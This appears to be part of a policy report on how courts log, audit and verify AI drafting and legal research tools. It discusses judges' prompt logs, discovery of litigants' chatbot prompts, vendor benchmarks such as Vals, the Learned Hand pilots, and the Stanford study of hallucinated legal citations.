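In the invented log, the judge opened one of the six links and approved the draft after sixteen minutes, which makes a full check of the order very unlikely. A long gap is weaker evidence that a full check took place, because a judge who approves a draft after two hours may have spent that time reading it or doing other work. The log can also miss checks that did happen, since a judge who looks up citations in printed reports or a separate database leaves no trace in the tool. Staff who know that somebody counts the opened links may open all six without reading any.

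Williams's point that policies can't replace evidence also applies to logs. A log that records only a reviewer's approval shows that somebody followed the procedure. To be evidence about errors, it must keep enough content for somebody else to recheck the work. Calculating an error or edit rate from the log requires the same content.

A court's logs also don't cover tools it doesn't control. The intern who used ChatGPT in Judge Neals's chambers would have left no record in an approved tool's log. New York first allowed staff to use the free version of ChatGPT, then took it off the approved list and blocked it on court-owned devices, according to Lebovits. The block doesn't extend to personal phones, though the policy still applies to court work done on them. Even while ChatGPT was allowed, New York would have learned little from a user's chat history, because the policy barred staff from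 entering party names or docket numbers into public tools, and it is hard to match a prompt to a case without them.

Closer monitoring of a court's approved tool makes unmonitored tools more attractive, especially to clerks who are embarrassed to ask basic questions. This trade-off deserves more study.

### The protection of a litigant's prompts

In *Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026), a business dispute on Long Island, one of the defendants, John Recchio, had no lawyer and used AI for his filings. The plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, for the prompts, uploads and outputs behind everything he had filed or sent them. They also asked for any others that mentioned the plaintiffs, the company in dispute or the claims in the case.

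New York law protects material that a party prepares solely in anticipation of litigation, unless the other side shows a substantial need for it and can't obtain its equivalent without undue hardship. The judge, Rhonda Fischer, had to decide whether prompts qualify for this protection even though the user has sent them to a company's servers.

Federal courts have split on whether people can reasonably expect privacy when they use AI tools. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal court in New York held in February 2026 that a criminal defendant's conversations with a public AI tool had no protection. Littler's *Litigating in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that the court relied on the tool's terms of service, which allowed the company to retain and share what users typed, so the defendant couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality. He had also used the tool without his lawyer's direction.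 In *Morgan v. V2X*, a civil case in which the plaintiff represented himself, a federal court in Colorado reasoned that people can expect some privacy when using these tools, even if they know that a company stores their data.

Fischer found *Morgan* more persuasive and quashed the subpoena. OpenAI doesn't have to produce the records unless a court later orders it to. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) reports that the Texas Business Court had protected another litigant's ChatGPT conversations a day earlier, on 3 June.

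*Assini* is a short decision by one trial judge, and the court published it as uncorrected and subject to revision. The subpoena covered any prompt that mentioned the company, and some of those prompts might have had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Those prompts would fail the "solely" test, but Fischer didn't consider them separately. She did write that Recchio's use of AI was frustrating the litigation, and she warned him that he could face sanctions if he ignored New York's rules on AI in court papers.

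Bloomberg Government's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation Requires Early In-House Scrutiny* argues for access to prompts and chat histories because they can bear on where a filing came from, whether its quotations are genuine and whether the person filing it acted in good faith. Good faith is the strongest reason for access, since an opponent can find a fabricated citation by looking it up but may need the prompts to show that the litigant knew it was false.

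### Should anyone read a judge's prompts?

*Assini* protects a party preparing for a lawsuit, and its reasoning doesn't apply to judges. A losing party would naturally ask for a judge's prompts on appeal, but the log would often add little, since anyone can check the order itself for a wrong deadline or an invented case. The log would be much more useful if the party suspected that the judge hadn't made the decision. Kerala forbids using AI to reach a finding, and New York forbids delegating judicial decisions. A ruling that a judge asked a chatbot to decide can look identical to one she reasoned out herself, and the prompt may be the only evidence of the difference. A disciplinary body would want the prompt for the same reason. Researchers want thousands of drafts with their corrections, and seldom need to know whose they are.

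One argument against access is that a judge who expects strangers to read her prompts may stop using the tool to test her views, and her rulings could get worse. A careful judge might ask the tool to draft the order both ways, or to make the best argument for the side she expects to rule against. To the losing party, a request to "draft an order granting the motion" looks like proof that she had already made up her mind.

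Some courts already protect judges' deliberations from disclosure. In *In the Matter of the Enforcement of a Subpoena* (2012), the highest court of Massachusetts recognised an absolute privilege for a judge's thought processes in deciding a case, including her notes and confidential exchanges with staff. The state's judicial conduct commission had demanded the material. The privilege doesn't cover questions about improper outside influence.

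A judge's prompt could fall on either side of that line because it resembles both a private note and a request for outside advice. New York's conduct rules let judges consult court staff and, if they notify the parties and let them respond, a disinterested legal expert. Lebovits thinks an AI tool doesn't fit naturally into either category. If he is right, a judge can't simply claim that her prompts are conversations with staff, though she can still argue that they are notes. The argument for protection seems strongest if she was testing her own reasoning and weakest if she asked the tool who should win.

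Logging also raises concerns about judicial independence, because the office that can search New York's logs runs the court system. A judge may fear that administrators will search the logs for something to use against her after an unpopular ruling. The parties also have an interest in who can see the logs, which may contain medical records, sealed filings or a child's name.

The vendor also keeps a copy of the log. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT logs in the ordinary course of business. In January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders that OpenAI produce 20 million of them, stripped of identifying details, in copyright lawsuits brought by news organisations and others. A judge who uses a public chatbot therefore leaves a record that outsiders may obtain for reasons unrelated to her case.

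### Sealed logs, inspectors and totals

A court can keep a full log but seal it, so that nobody can open an entry without an order from a judge outside the case. That judge could read the prompts privately and release only those that bear on a specific complaint. This suits appeals and disciplinary cases, which concern a single ruling. But a party needs some ground for suspicion before asking for access, and the best ground may be inside the sealed log.

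An inspector could read a random sample of logs every few months, without waiting for a complaint, and report the errors without naming the judges. She should be independent of both the vendor and the court's administrators, and have enough legal training to recognise a misstated holding. The AI Act gives regulators a version of this power by requiring providers of high-risk systems to give a competent authority access to the logs under their control when it makes a reasoned request. The Act also says that this kind of supervision must not affect judicial independence, but doesn't explain how that applies to logs containing a judge's half-formed views.

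Publishing only totals exposes the least information. A court could report how many drafts its judges requested and how many they changed, without releasing any text. But in a court with three judges, even totals may identify someone, and outsiders can't check the figures without seeing the underlying records.

Releasing the texts with names removed would let outsiders check them, but removing names protects people less well in court files than in ordinary chats. Anyone with access to the public docket can identify both parties from a prompt about a tenant who left on 3 March and a landlord who wrote on 29 March. Disclosing which tool someone used while withholding the content is safer. The *Morgan* court did something similar when it ordered the plaintiff to identify his AI tool while applying work-product protection, the federal rule for material prepared for litigation. Courts could do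 the same for their own orders by publishing the tool, the model version and the task.

A sealed log is useful only if it is kept until someone has a reason to open it. In *Campos v. Munoz*, the San Diego dog dispute, the losing side first raised the fake cases during the appeal, about a year after the order. A court that deleted its logs after six months, the minimum under the AI Act, would no longer have had them by then.

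## External audit: who tests the tools and with what access

A query log helps a court trace errors in a tool it already uses. Before buying a tool, a court needs its error rate measured by someone who neither sells the tool nor depends on it. Much of what vendors and courts call testing isn't independent in this way.

### Four ways to test a tool

| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | Who scores the answers | What access the testers have | Who sees the result |
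|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own test | The vendor | The vendor, or people it pays | Everything the vendor has | The vendor, which decides what to publish |
| Court's pilot | The court, often with the vendor's advice | Judges and their staff | The finished product and real case files | The court, and usually the vendor |
| Benchmark with the vendor's consent | The organiser | Graders the organiser recruits | The finished product, for as long as the vendor allows | Everyone, unless the vendor withdraws |
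| Independent test without consent | The researchers | The researchers | Whatever a subscriber gets | Everyone |

*There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the institutions with the resources and access to test legal AI tools properly have conflicts of interest, while more independent ones lack funds or technical skill. Law firms that buy the tools could test them on real work, but a firm that finds the best one has a reason not to tell its competitors.

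### Vendors' own tests

A vendor can test its tool after every change and inspect every part of it. But it also chooses the questions, and that choice can determine the result. After an academic test found that a Thomson Reuters research tool hallucinated on 33% of questions, the company published its own error rate for the first time, reporting 10%. Guha and colleagues say different questions may explain the gap, but outsiders can't tell without knowing how the company built its test.

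They also describe a press release in which Paxton AI, another vendor, claimed accuracy above 94% on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". All the questions were about whether one case had explicitly overruled another. Programs that use only which words appear in a text, and not their order, get nearly all of them right.

Some vendors now run more detailed tests. In August 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) described CoCoBench, which distinguishes between fabricated authorities, claims with no citation, faulty reasoning and statements attributed to the wrong source. A buyer would learn much more from those categories than from one accuracy score, but would still be relying on a test the seller designed.

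Even a scrupulous vendor has to guess what to test, because the confidentiality of its clients' work often prevents it from seeing what they use the tool for.

### The Learned Hand pilots

Learned Hand had published no accuracy or bias results for its judicial drafting tool when CalMatters reported on the California pilots in May 2026, and none appear to have come out since. The main evidence about the tool therefore comes from the courts' pilots, and the public has seen very little of that evidence so far.

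The Michigan Supreme Court ran a pilot before it signed a contract in August 2025. According to a press release from Learned Hand (2025), staff compared the tool's output with the court's work from past cases. The Los Angeles Times reports that the court has since used the tool to review applications for permission to appeal.

Comparing the tool with past work is a sensible way to start because the files are real, the court already has an answer for each one, and a mistake harms nobody. But the court's old memo may be wrong. The Stanford audit of default judgments in Los Angeles found plenty of errors that staff had made without AI. When the tool and the old memo disagree, someone has to work out which is correct, preferably without knowing which one the tool wrote. The court's published decision may also have been in the language model's training data, which would make the test too easy.

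The press release doesn't mention how the court handled either problem, and it gives no number of cases, error rate or examples of disagreement. The court later bought the tool, so presumably it was satisfied, but another court can't use that as a measurement.

In Los Angeles, the $314,000 pilot runs into early 2027. In a March 2026 press release on Business Wire, Shlomo Klapper, Learned Hand's chief executive, said the court put the company through "a rigorous evaluation". David Slayton, the court's executive officer, told CalMatters that further evaluations would happen every quarter and that the tool wouldn't move beyond civil cases until they showed it was effective. He didn't specify what the evaluations involve.

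A spokesperson later said that the court holds the tool to the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. The court has not announced a score that the tool must reach. A criterion like "no more than one memo in a hundred may omit a controlling case" could stop an expansion, but "sound analysis" probably could not unless someone first decided how much unsound analysis to allow.

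The criteria matter because the contract allows much riskier uses. It covers motions to suppress, which help decide what evidence prosecutors may present at trial, and motions for post-conviction relief, which come from people already convicted. It would also permit use on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. Two judges who lead the court's criminal branch raised that possibility at a lunch for colleagues in March. Slayton and Klapper both denied any plan to do it, and a spokesperson said that no such use had begun.

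The court would need a separate test for each new task, because good results on civil motions wouldn't justify any of these uses. A tool that summarises a contract dispute accurately may still miss the racial undertone of a remark made at trial, and a mistake could keep somebody in prison. Samantha Jessner, the judge who chairs the court's technology committee, told CalMatters that until recently she hadn't known the tool might be used outside the civil division.

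Riverside County's $10,000 agreement is more modest. Seven civil and probate attorneys have access, and the court says they don't use the tool to draft tentative rulings. Jason Galkin, the court's chief executive, said it has no criteria for expansion because it is still asking whether the tool helps staff. However, staff can find a tool helpful because it saves them time they used to spend finding errors. Court executives have already discussed criminal work with the company and suggested that the company focus on matters with the largest paper records, such as death penalty petitions.

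### Live cases or old ones?

Accounts of the Los Angeles pilot conflict. In March, court officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling, and that AI-assisted orders would go through independent review before publication. That requirement suggests live use, since a judge has no reason to adopt a tentative ruling on a motion she has already decided. In May, a spokesperson told CalMatters that the court was testing the tool only on decided motions, separately from live cases, and was "several months, if not years" from implementing it. In the same article, Slayton described six judges and their attorneys using it mainly to research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings.

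The contract allows testing on live cases. In March, officials may have been describing rules for a later stage, or the court may have changed its plans, and the public statements don't show which. Litigants can't easily find out either, because both California courts refused to say whether plaintiffs know about the testing, and their policies require disclosure only when generative AI wrote an entire document.

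Testing a tool on decided cases lets the court compare its draft with a known outcome, but the judge reading the draft knows it is a test and isn't under the usual time pressure. Only live use can show how many errors judges catch under that pressure, but it exposes real parties to the errors they miss. A court could start with decided cases and then move to live ones, with a second person independently checking every draft.

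### The Vals reports

The best-known benchmarks run with vendors' consent come from Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems. Its *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025, compared four legal AI tools with lawyers working without them. It covered seven tasks: extracting data, answering questions about documents, summarising them, marking up changes to contracts, analysing transcripts, building chronologies and searching EDGAR, the database of American company filings.

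Harvey's assistant received the highest overall score, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores*. Thomson Reuters entered CoCounsel in four tasks, and its *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* advertises scores from 73.2% to 89.6%, each more than ten points above the lawyers. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that vLex's Vincent AI beat the lawyers on three tasks, and that Vecflow's Oliver beat them on two of the five it entered.

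Vendors chose which tasks their tools attempted, so the tools' average scores aren't comparable. CoCounsel had the highest average across its four tasks, but nobody knows how it would have done on the other three. Oliver was the only tool to attempt the EDGAR searches.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025), a separate study of legal research, tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT on 200 questions about American law. Six large law firms helped write the questions and reference answers. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions, with two weeks to do so and access to any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing where it came from. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

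The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the three specialist tools on questions where they gave a response. The specialist tools scored an average of six points higher on sources. On the fourteen questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores fell by an average of fourteen points.

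Headlines about AI beating lawyers need some qualification. The lawyers had fewer zero scores than the AI products, and they often lost marks because their answers, though correct, were short and lacked some element of the reference answer. The test also allowed no follow-up questions or added context, which isn't how lawyers normally do research. The instructions named the jurisdiction to search, which removed one possible source of error for the research tools.

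Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. Vals AI reports that the AI products' average beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that when the lawyers won, they did so by an average of 9. Those figures imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the reported lead is only 5 to 9 points. Vals may have calculated the margins over a different set of comparisons, but it doesn't explain the difference in the report.

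Graders could give partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of the answers were wrong. The same score could come from a few very bad answers or from many small flaws. A court that wants to estimate how many bad memos will reach its judges would need the individual scores.

### When vendors withdraw

Vals tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. LexisNexis entered Lexis+ AI in the February study, then withdrew it from every task except legal research, which Vals was saving for the later report. That report omits Lexis+ AI and the research products of Thomson Reuters and vLex. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part but didn't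 want its results made public.

Suppose six products score 85, 80, 75, 65, 60 and 55 on a test where lawyers score 69. The products average 70, and three score below the lawyers. If those three withdraw, the published average is 80 and every remaining product scores above the lawyers. Each published score is still accurate, but anyone who treats the remaining products as typical of the market will overestimate how well its products perform.

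A missing product may not have done badly, though. A vendor might object to the questions or be about to replace the version that Vals tested. Legal IT Insider wrote that people would read LexisNexis's withdrawal as damning, "rightly or wrongly". The risk of such damage to their reputation is the main thing discouraging vendors from withdrawing, but only if the organiser names those that do. The February report named LexisNexis, but the October report did not name the vendors that signed up for legal research and then chose not to be included.

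The organiser could publish the list of entrants before testing starts and state beside each missing score that the vendor withdrew. Some vendors would then refuse to enter, and the benchmark would cover even less of the market, but readers would know which scores were missing.

Relying on vendors' consent can also compromise the organiser's independence. Vals discloses a customer relationship with at least one participant. Blind scoring limits the potential harm, but a company that sells services to the vendors it tests isn't fully an external auditor.

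### Testing without permission

Researchers who test a tool without asking for the vendor's consent can publish unfavorable results, as a Stanford team did with Lexis and Westlaw in 2024. But they first need access to the product, and Guha and colleagues note that most legal AI tools are available only to institutional customers such as law firms. Academics also get little credit for repeating a test on the next year's version, and journals usually expect them to publish their questions, which vendors can then train on.

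*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes several more tests of this kind from Stanford. In one, a Westlaw tool for surveying statutes was asked to list all federal crimes. It found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's general-purpose Gemini Deep Research, and invented 121. In August 2026 Ho and Martin asked the Westlaw tool to compare several states' open meetings laws. It analysed a pension funding law for Pennsylvania and gave no answer for Tennessee, which does have an open meetings law. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also made mistakes, but gave a more complete and accurate answer for at least seven of ten states.

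The open meetings comparison used a single query, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often. Ho also directs the Stanford lab that built its own system for surveying statutes, so he isn't a complete outsider. Still, a buyer would want to know about these failures, and Ho and Martin say LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have opted out of other efforts to compare providers.

A public body could combine independence with proper funding. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested face recognition software since 1994. Vendors submit their systems, and the institute tests them on private data so that vendors can't easily prepare for the exact test. Guha and colleagues recommend this model for legal AI if someone can fund it. A legal testing program would be harder to run, because whether a face matches a photograph has a fixed answer, while the right answer to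 a question about eviction can differ between counties and change from year to year.

### What an auditor can see

Most auditors see only the tool's answers. They can count the errors in those answers but may miss a fault that their questions don't trigger. Suppose the tool in the deposit dispute keeps retrieving old versions of amended statutes. If none of the auditor's 200 questions involves a recent amendment, the audit will miss this fault. An auditor who can search the database directly will find the old statutes in an afternoon.

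Access to the tool's intermediate steps also helps to find omissions. Ho and Martin had Claude Fable 5 examine objections to a federal agency's repeal of its environmental regulations. The agency had received 88,800 public comments. In 18 minutes the system downloaded over 500,000 words of them and wrote a structured memo with citations. Ho and Martin had to read the record of its searches to find that it had taken only the top ten results from each. It could have missed an objection that only one organisation raised, and a judge reading the polished memo would have had no reason to suspect this.

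With still more access, an auditor could read the vendor's hidden instructions to the model, switch off retrieval or swap the model, and see which change removes an error. This would help establish the error's cause and predict where else the tool will fail. Access to the inside of the language model itself is harder to arrange. CalMatters reports that Learned Hand combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it presumably couldn't offer that access.

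Williams, citing research on AI audits, argues that testers who see only outputs miss some failures, so their results are lower bounds on the true failure rate. This is right about hidden faults, but an auditor who asks unusually hard questions can find a higher error rate than lawyers would encounter in ordinary work. The result is therefore a lower bound only for the kind of work the questions represent.

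### How long an audit stays valid

An audit covers only one version of a tool, and Williams cites research showing that performance can change even when the model's name doesn't. Even a tool that hasn't changed can start giving wrong answers after a legislature amends a statute.

Vals collected its research answers in July 2025, more than a year ago, and published them in October. It warned in the report that the specialist tools' advantage over ChatGPT in sources might narrow because of a newer method of extended web research, which, to its knowledge, none of them had adopted. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Vals has stopped running *CaseLaw*, its test of language models on Canadian court cases, on new models because scores have levelled off.

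The obvious remedy is to keep a private set of questions and run it again whenever the model, the database or the vendor's instructions change. Most of the work is in scoring. The Vals research study used two graders for each of five sets of 200 answers, which means at least 2,000 gradings. A court could rerun a smaller set after minor updates and save the full test for major ones, though a small set may miss a modest decline. Los Angeles's quarterly evaluations could serve this purpose if the court uses the same questions each time and records which version it tested. But the product uses models from three suppliers, so several updates could easily fall between two evaluations.

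### What the contract should allow

Customers won't know to retest a tool after an update if the vendor doesn't tell them about it. Ho and Martin recommend that courts require vendors to give notice of material changes to their models. They also want contracts to limit a vendor's ability to give judges a different product from everyone else. They cite Uber, which identified police regulators and showed them a fake version of its app with "phantom cars" that never arrived. A vendor could also give an auditor a different product if it knows which account is hers.

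The contract should also allow the court to test the tool with its own questions and publish the results, since some software licences forbid customers to publish them. It should let the court see the retrieved passages and the model version. Access needs to last long enough to correct mistakes in the test. Vals found a faulty question late in its research study and had to discard it because the vendors had already cut off access, so it couldn't collect new answers.

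Ho and Martin also recommend that model providers retain no data from the courts. This protects judges' deliberations, but the court then has to store the prompts and outputs itself so that an auditor can examine them.

A small court has little power to demand such terms, and a $10,000 pilot won't pay for 2,000 gradings. According to Williams, experts from the National Center for State Courts, which advises American state courts, recommend "independent testing and evaluation for accuracy, reliability, and utility". He objects that when each court or legal aid office runs its own tests, the tests are small, their results are private and impossible to compare, and the work falls on those least equipped to do it.

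Courts could share the work of testing. Ho and Martin propose a secure test environment, run by the judiciary, where judges put the same question to several models, inspect the sources and steps, and compare the answers with known outcomes. Stanford runs something similar for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers and some part-time help, and pays tens of thousands of dollars a month for the models. That seems affordable for a national court system. But the environment would give judges access to general-purpose models, so it wouldn't test a finished product like Learned Hand's unless the vendor agreed to connect it. Someone would still have to write the reference answers.

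### What a certificate covers

Vendors often offer certificates as evidence that their tools are trustworthy, but most of these certificates concern security. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, for example, shows that an outside body has checked how the company protects data against an international standard for managing information security. Courts should care about data protection, but a secure tool can still cite a case that doesn't exist.

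ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, comes closer to the subject because it covers how an organisation manages AI. A certified company has to assess the risks of its AI systems, assign responsibility for the systems, monitor them and correct problems. The auditor checks that this management system exists and works. The standard sets no maximum rate of fabricated citations or missed cases, and certification doesn't require anyone to test the product on a set of legal questions. A buyer can reasonably ask a certified vendor for its test results, since a company with a working management system ought to have some.

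Williams explains that in New York, approval by the court system's technology division means only that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task. The court system's policy also warns that general-purpose AI tools are unsuitable for legal writing and research, a category that includes its preferred chatbot, Copilot Chat.

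## What a linked citation proves and what it does not

A court that can't get an independent audit still has the vendor's assurances. Vendors of research tools usually say that the citations are verified and that users can click each one to open its source. "Verified" can mean at least seven different things, and a working link establishes only one or two of them, so a buyer can't confirm the whole assurance just by opening the links.

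### Seven claims in one word

Suppose the deposit memo states that a landlord who sends his list of deductions late can't deduct anything. It cites page 412 of *Ortega v. Pell*, an invented case, and quotes the words "late notice forfeits every deduction". Someone who calls this citation verified could be making any of these claims:

| Claim | How it could be false | What the link establishes |
|---|---|---|
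| The link opens | The user gets an error page | The click settles it |
| It opens the cited case | It opens a parking dispute from the same volume | The click settles it, if the reader compares the name, court and date |
| The quotation is verbatim | The opinion has "may forfeit", not "forfeits" | Nothing, until the reader finds the words |
| The page is right | The sentence is on page 431 | Nothing, unless the link opens at page 412 |
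| The case is still good law | A higher court overruled it last year | Nothing, without a record of later decisions |
| The passage supports the statement | The sentence is the tenant's argument, which the court rejected | Nothing, until the reader has understood the passage |
| No controlling authority is missing | A newer appeal ruling lets late landlords deduct unpaid rent | Nothing, because no link leads to a case the memo doesn't cite |

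Comparing the case names matters because a false citation can still lead to a real decision. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a judge who looked for *Taylor v. Hott*, cited in an immigration case, and found an unrelated decision about commercial arbitration. Software that builds links from volume and page numbers alone could easily have linked that citation.

Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a database that tracks how later courts have treated each decision. LexisNexis has Shepard's and Westlaw has KeyCite. A legal AI tool can show the citator's warning next to a link, but the warning applies only to the linked case, and the answer may depend on an older case discussed in it. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI gave an outdated test for abortion laws and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. No court had overturned *Reynolds*,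 but the test came from its description of *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled.

Magesh and colleagues also observed Westlaw's tool stating rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that it wrote the text first, added citations afterwards and left out any with a red flag in KeyCite. If so, the vendor could truthfully report that no citation in the answer had a red flag, even though the statements most likely to be false had no citation.

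A linked case can contain the right words without supporting the tool's claim. Lexis+ AI stated that sleeping on state land without permission was a crime in Missouri, and cited *Byrd v. State*. A reader who searched that opinion would find the law described there, but the court struck it down. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that support also depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the case. For instance, a court ruling on a landlord's motion to dismiss may only assume that the tenant's account is true.

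An answer can also mislead even if it cites the controlling case and every link works. Lexis+ AI's answer to the researchers was that a federal appeals court had not settled a question about retaliation for taking family leave. It cited the controlling case, *Lapham v. Walgreen*, alongside two older lower-court rulings as if all three had equal weight.

What a link proves also depends on how the tool creates it. In one LexisNexis product, users can choose a general-purpose model such as GPT-5.1 to write the text. According to LawNext (2025), a legal technology news site, the product then verifies and links whatever it recognises as a legal citation. A link added this way shows that the citation matches an entry in the database, but not that the model had access to the opinion when it described the case.

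### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis released Lexis+ AI to all its American customers in October 2023, promising "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. Legal IT Insider's *LexisNexis announces the general availability of Lexis+ AI for US customers* includes the same phrase. The promise covered only citations from the start, but the headline in LawNext (2023), a specialist site, extended it to answers.

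LexisNexis has since changed its wording. In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen (2024), a vice president at LexisNexis, promises that all linked citations are "verified and reliable". Wellen called them "100% hallucination-free" in an earlier copy of the post. The new wording sounds more modest but is arguably a stronger promise, since a real case that contradicts the memo isn't a reliable citation for it. Wellen also concedes in both copies that no AI tool is completely accurate. LexisNexis still advertises "linked hallucination-free legal citations" on an undated sign-on page.

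In February 2026 LexisNexis renamed the product Lexis+ with Protégé. On its product page, *Lexis+ with Protégé*, the company now says that citations "can be verified for validation, status, and treatment", which describes a check customers can run, not one that every citation has passed. LexisNexis (2025) told users to trust only linked citations, but to vet every linked citation before using it. These instructions are consistent only if "trust" means believing that the source exists.

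Thomson Reuters and Casetext, which it bought in 2023, made broader claims about whole answers. *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, the preprint of the Stanford study, quotes Casetext's claim that its CoCounsel product "does not make up facts". LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes Thomson Reuters promising checks that "ensure our answers are grounded in good law". Thomson Reuters now invites small firms to "cite with confidence" using what it calls "Fiduciary-Grade AI". It would be hard to test whether a product meets that description. However, a Thomson Reuters article about courts presents "Do not trust until verified" as the new norm.

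Learned Hand advertises hyperlinked cases and a fact-checking protocol called Deep Verify, according to a personal blog, Perfect for Roquefort Cheese's *gort-appointed attorney (13. 278)* (2026). The post doesn't explain what Deep Verify checks, and a court would need a better source before relying on it. LawNext (2026) reports that the company is also building tools that flag when lawyers "bend the truth". To do that well, the tools would have to judge whether a source supports a statement, which is much harder than linking to the source.

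### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues tested these promises in spring 2024 and published the final version in April 2025. They wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools got wrong. Of these, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation; 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law; 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion; and 22 contained a false premise.

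The graders first decided whether each answer was correct. One false statement made the whole answer incorrect, but a true answer that covered only part of the question counted as correct. They then checked whether the cited sources supported the main statements of each correct answer. The paper illustrates this with a question about whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage:

- "Yes", citing *Obergefell*, the case that established the right, is accurate.
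- "Yes", citing *Miranda*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded.
- "Yes" with no citation is incomplete, and so is a refusal to answer.
- "No" is incorrect.

The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had no legal database to search. Lexis+ AI accurately answered 65% of the questions and Westlaw 42%. Answers that were neither accurate nor hallucinated were incomplete. Excluding these raises the hallucination rates to about 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw.

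Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so Westlaw had more chances to get something wrong. If errors were spread evenly through the text, a 100-word passage would have about an 11% chance of containing one in a Westlaw answer and an 8% chance in a Lexis+ AI answer. Length may explain much of the gap in their error rates, though probably not all of it. That explanation doesn't help the user much, because someone still has to check the extra 131 words.

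The 17% figure doesn't refute LexisNexis's promise about linked citations, because Magesh and colleagues didn't measure how often a link opened the wrong document. When they asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case by a different judge. That citation is free of hallucination only in the narrow sense that the case exists. They point out that a tool linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet the same standard.

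The causes of the errors suggest how much opening the linked sources would have helped. The researchers found reasoning errors in 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, and often the retrieved documents looked relevant but the model misread them. A lawyer who opened the source had a fair chance of noticing the mistake. Among Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, 47% involved poor retrieval and 28% involved reasoning errors, though one answer could have several causes. When the tool has retrieved the wrong case, reading it may show that it doesn't fit, but the reader still has to find the right one.

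The researchers made the test questions hard on purpose and don't present the percentages as error rates for everyday legal work. Grading also required judgment. A fourth person independently relabelled 48 answers and agreed with the original labels 85% of the time. That is decent agreement for this kind of work, but it leaves some labels open to dispute.

### The first version tested a different product

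The researchers released the first version of the study in May 2024 without results for Westlaw's research tool. They had tested Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, which searches only the company's how-to guides, checklists and articles. The tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions and accurate answers to fewer than 20%.

According to LawNext, Thomson Reuters objected that the product was never meant for researching cases and statutes and "would understandably not perform well". In one of the study's examples, the researchers had asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. She didn't dissent, but the product answered as if she had. Greg Lambert, a law firm's chief knowledge officer, put the same question to the Westlaw tool, which corrected the false premise.

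The critics were right that the comparison was unfair, but Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that his team had asked Thomson Reuters for the Westlaw tool three times without getting it. The company granted access after the controversy, and the researchers ran the questions in late May. The new results came out about a week after LawNext's first report (LawNext, 2024). The Westlaw tool answered far more of the questions than Ask Practical Law AI had, but it hallucinated on a third of them.

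A second complaint was about a quotation. The study cited Mike Dahn, a Thomson Reuters executive, as saying that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". He was talking about the Westlaw tool, which the study's first version didn't test, and he meant only invented authorities. He added that the company rarely saw "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". That may well have been true, and the 33% figure doesn't contradict that because it counts every false or misgrounded answer.

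Jeff Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, said the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly than the company did, and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate. He said "linked" means the user can review the reference through a hyperlink, and a missing link means the company couldn't match the citation to its data. He also said an upgrade in late April had addressed many of the problems.

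LexisNexis still used the study to promote its tool. On 1 June it published *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), which advertised that the tool was accurate more than three times as often as the Thomson Reuters product. That comparison was with Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI was accurate about one and a half times as often as the Westlaw tool.

### Evidence since 2024

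The vendors have replaced the products that the researchers tested, and LLRX rightly advises caution about applying the results to current ones. No independent researcher appears to have repeated the test on the current products, and Vals AI's later benchmark of research tools included neither company. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still gives 17% to 33% as the figures for commercial tools. Those figures may now be much too high, but nobody outside the companies can show by how much.

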